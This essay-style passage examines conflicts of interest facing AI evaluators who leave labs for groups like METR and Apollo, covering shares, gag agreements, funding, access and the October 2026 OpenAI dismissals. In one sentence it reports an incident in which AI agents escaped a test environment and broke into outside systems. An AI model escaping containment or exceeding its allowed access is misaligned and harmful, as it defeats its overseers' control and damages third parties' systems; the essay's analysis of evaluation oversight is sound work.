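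In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) objects to an arrangement in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He argues that the public can't be expected to trust evaluators with such backers, however honest the evaluators are. He doesn't show that any donor influenced an assessment, and a donor with a stake in Anthropic has less control over METR than a paying client would.

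Some evaluators do charge the labs. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, generally asks for a market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo's staff want evaluation to become an established industry and think evaluators should earn a fair price. The fee can't depend on what the evaluators find, and Apollo refuses grants and investments from organizations it evaluates. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, so a researcher who moved there would not be joining an independent organization in the sense used here.

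Apollo's rules stop a lab from buying a good verdict outright, but the lab can still give its next contract to a more lenient evaluator. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 crisis, when banks could choose who rated their mortgage securities.

Anthropic invested in the interpretability start-up Goodfire in an April 2025 funding round, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire is partly owned by a competitor of the company it is assessing. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

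A downturn could make a nonprofit evaluator more dependent on a lab that pays it. Suppose the nonprofit gets $7 million a year from donors and $3 million in fees from a researcher's old lab. If donations fall 44%, as in the earlier example of a crash, the lab's share of the nonprofit's income rises from 30% to 43%, even if its fees stay the same. METR's rules protect it from this, but it would have to cut its budget if donations fell.

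### The shares she still holds

If a damning report reduced the lab's share price by 5%, the evaluator would lose $100,000, more than a quarter of her yearly salary. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, so she couldn't take part. Apollo would also keep her off the assessment.

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest. In a test that Bak-Coleman quotes from its policy, staff write down the details of every potential conflict and what each person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Someone with $2 million in the company under review would surely fail. For a former employee who has sold her shares, the result depends on how recently she left and how much of the assessment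 she did.

The simplest solution is for the evaluator to sell her shares once the lock-up ends and work on something else until then. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. This took longer than she wanted because OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and didn't let her donate the shares or give them to a colleague. In 2021, when she couldn't sell, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. The same pledge would cut the evaluator's loss from a damning report to $20,000.

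Assigning her to a rival lab's model would create the opposite problem, since a bad verdict on the rival might raise the value of her shares. Under a rule American heart doctors use for this kind of conflict, a member of a guideline panel who has ties to a competing drug company can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

The US government is stricter than most nonprofits about its employees' investments. A federal employee commits a crime if she works on a matter that affects her own investments, though there are exceptions, including for small holdings. Officials who have to sell investments can often postpone the capital gains tax, which would help someone who joined Anthropic early.

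A researcher who has sold her shares might still want her old job back. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organizations, has a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Evaluators who use its checklist state whether anyone on the assessment also works for the lab or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that this omits people who have just left and people who are negotiating a job. By comparison, the journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

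Both omissions have come up at METR. While METR was assessing Anthropic in the fall of 2026, one of its evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist didn't mention his old job. The job talks are less damning than they sound, because Bak-Coleman's evidence for them is METR's own disclosures. Still, the prospect of a job can matter more than a shareholding. In the earlier example, a lab job paid $550,000 a year more than a nonprofit one, far more than the evaluator in that example would lose on her shares.

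A crash could weaken or strengthen these incentives. If the share price falls to $40, her holding is worth $800,000, and a further 5% fall costs her only $40,000. But a bad report could do much more damage to a lab that is struggling to raise money. If it cut the price by 20%, she would lose $160,000. People also tend to hold on to shares that have fallen, hoping they will recover, so more of those who move in a slump may arrive with shares unsold. Labs would have fewer jobs to offer these researchers, but anyone waiting for hiring to resume would have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

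### What she may say

Lab employees typically sign confidentiality agreements that last after the job ends. If the evaluator knows that her old team rushed a safety test, she can't put that in her assessment or tell her new colleagues where to look. If they discover it themselves, they can publish only what their own agreement with the lab allows, and the lab may suspect that she tipped them off.

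A *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticize a company, goes further because it can cover opinions and facts that are already public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign one, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and said it would release former employees from it unless the promise was mutual.

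Barnes was one of those who had signed. OpenAI told her by email that it would release her from the clause, but the original agreement required both sides to sign any change in writing, so she wasn't sure the email was binding. She couldn't recall ever holding back for fear of a financial penalty. She thought confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power restrained researchers more. A lab can lose interest in working with a critic, for instance, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many researchers also want people to see them as neutral experts, not campaigners.

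Barnes was also cautious because she wanted labs to trust her with confidential information. An evaluator needs that trust more than most researchers do, so moving to METR may not make someone freer to speak. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR could use the same system to keep an evaluator away from information about her old lab until she has sold her shares.

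Labs also have some control over what evaluators publish. For a report on risks inside four AI companies, METR let each company decide which of its non-public evidence could appear, but not what METR concluded from it. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. Labs can have good reasons for redactions, such as keeping a security flaw from attackers, but readers can't check whether a redaction was justified because they can't see what was removed.

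Mass layoffs could leave many more researchers bound by promises not to criticize their former employers. Companies often make severance pay conditional on signing a new agreement, while someone who resigns usually has little to gain by signing one. At a salary of $400,000, six months of severance is worth $200,000, which is hard to refuse for someone whose shares have just lost most of their value. OpenAI's 2024 change doesn't bind other labs. An independent organization could pay for a lawyer to review the agreement before a recruit signs it.

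### The October 2026 dismissals

Current employees can also get into trouble over what they tell outsiders. OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. One, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. The other two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

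*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organization. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a company spokesperson who accused the three of breaking "the trust essential to our work" but didn't specify what they had shared.

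In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published on October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that OpenAI was working out its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Balesni had been seeking an agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning readable, which meant talking to outsiders. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

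According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak also said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to METR or the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes an internal memo that praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation for raising concerns.

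The public record doesn't show who is right. No outside reviewer is known to have examined the evidence, and OpenAI may have reasons it can't disclose. Either way, employees who can't tell which rule their colleagues broke will probably share less with METR, even when they are allowed to, and that would harm outside evaluation. They would have more to lose in a downturn, because a fired researcher would have trouble finding another lab job.

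The three feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors less access. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendation to bring auditors into the company, and its November agreement with Goodfire shows that it hasn't abandoned the idea.

### Whose models and data she needs

METR refuses the labs' money but accepts free use of their models, sometimes for research unrelated to any evaluation. These donations can be large. OpenAI gave roughly $400,000 in credits for one investigation, which is more than the evaluator's salary.

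METR could replace such credits with donors' money. The labs' permission to test models before release, inspect training or question staff would be much harder to replace, because an outsider can't simply buy it. Barnes once wrote that labs' willingness to share access and information limited outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity or expertise did.

Anthropic's criteria for independence also exclude evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally. A METR team that uses Anthropic's equipment and office space is hard to count as independent under a strict reading of those criteria. The access is still useful because it lets METR check claims it would otherwise have to trust.

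Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, largely because Anthropic can withdraw anything it has granted METR. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them after a critical report. METR can publish its findings and tell the public if it loses access, which would embarrass a company that had promised openness. This gives METR some influence, but much less than a regulator has.

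Gyges also objects to personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Hiring many people from the labs would make such conflicts harder to avoid. If METR grew from 40 people to 50 by hiring ten from Anthropic, and kept them off Anthropic assessments for four years, a fifth of its staff couldn't work on the company they knew best. If it let them take part, critics would have more grounds to object.

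Besides cutting back on free credits, a lab short of money might lay off the engineers who set up access and answer evaluators' questions. It might also fear that a bad report would scare off investors. But a lab that needs to reassure customers may want an outside assessment more than before. The greater danger is that it will become choosier about who carries it out. If it shut the evaluator out, studying models that anyone can download wouldn't teach her much about what her old lab is building.

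### Whether to refuse industry money

METR doesn't accept gifts from lab employees, so it can't draw on the largest new source of money in the field, which is the shares pledged by Anthropic staff and matched by the company. Refusing this money could leave laid-off researchers with fewer places to work, especially in a slump, when other donors have less to give.

Suppose METR has 40 people and could hire ten more with $6 million a year in donations from lab employees. If the value of its work is proportional to the size of its staff multiplied by the trust people place in its findings, the larger METR does more good only if accepting the money reduces trust by less than a fifth. Nobody has measured how much trust it would lose, but having to withdraw an assessment because of a donor could easily reduce trust by more than a fifth.

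The usual defense of refusing gifts from lab employees is that an evaluation is of little use if the public doubts it. Such doubts are already common. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that some outside evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. METR gave up lab employees' gifts, yet Gyges and Bak-Coleman still don't consider it independent. They object to its donors, friendships and reliance on access, which the ban doesn't change. But their criticism would be much more damaging if METR also took money from employees of the labs it was assessing.

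Nonprofits have less reason to refuse lab employees' gifts for research that others can check. If a nonprofit publishes a new way to detect deception in a model, along with its code, other researchers can see whether it works, whoever paid for it. An assessment of an unreleased model requires much more trust, because few outsiders can repeat the tests. Nonprofits that do checkable research could therefore take lab employees' gifts, while donors with no ties to the labs pay for evaluations. The evaluator could work at a nonprofit that does checkable research until she has sold her shares.
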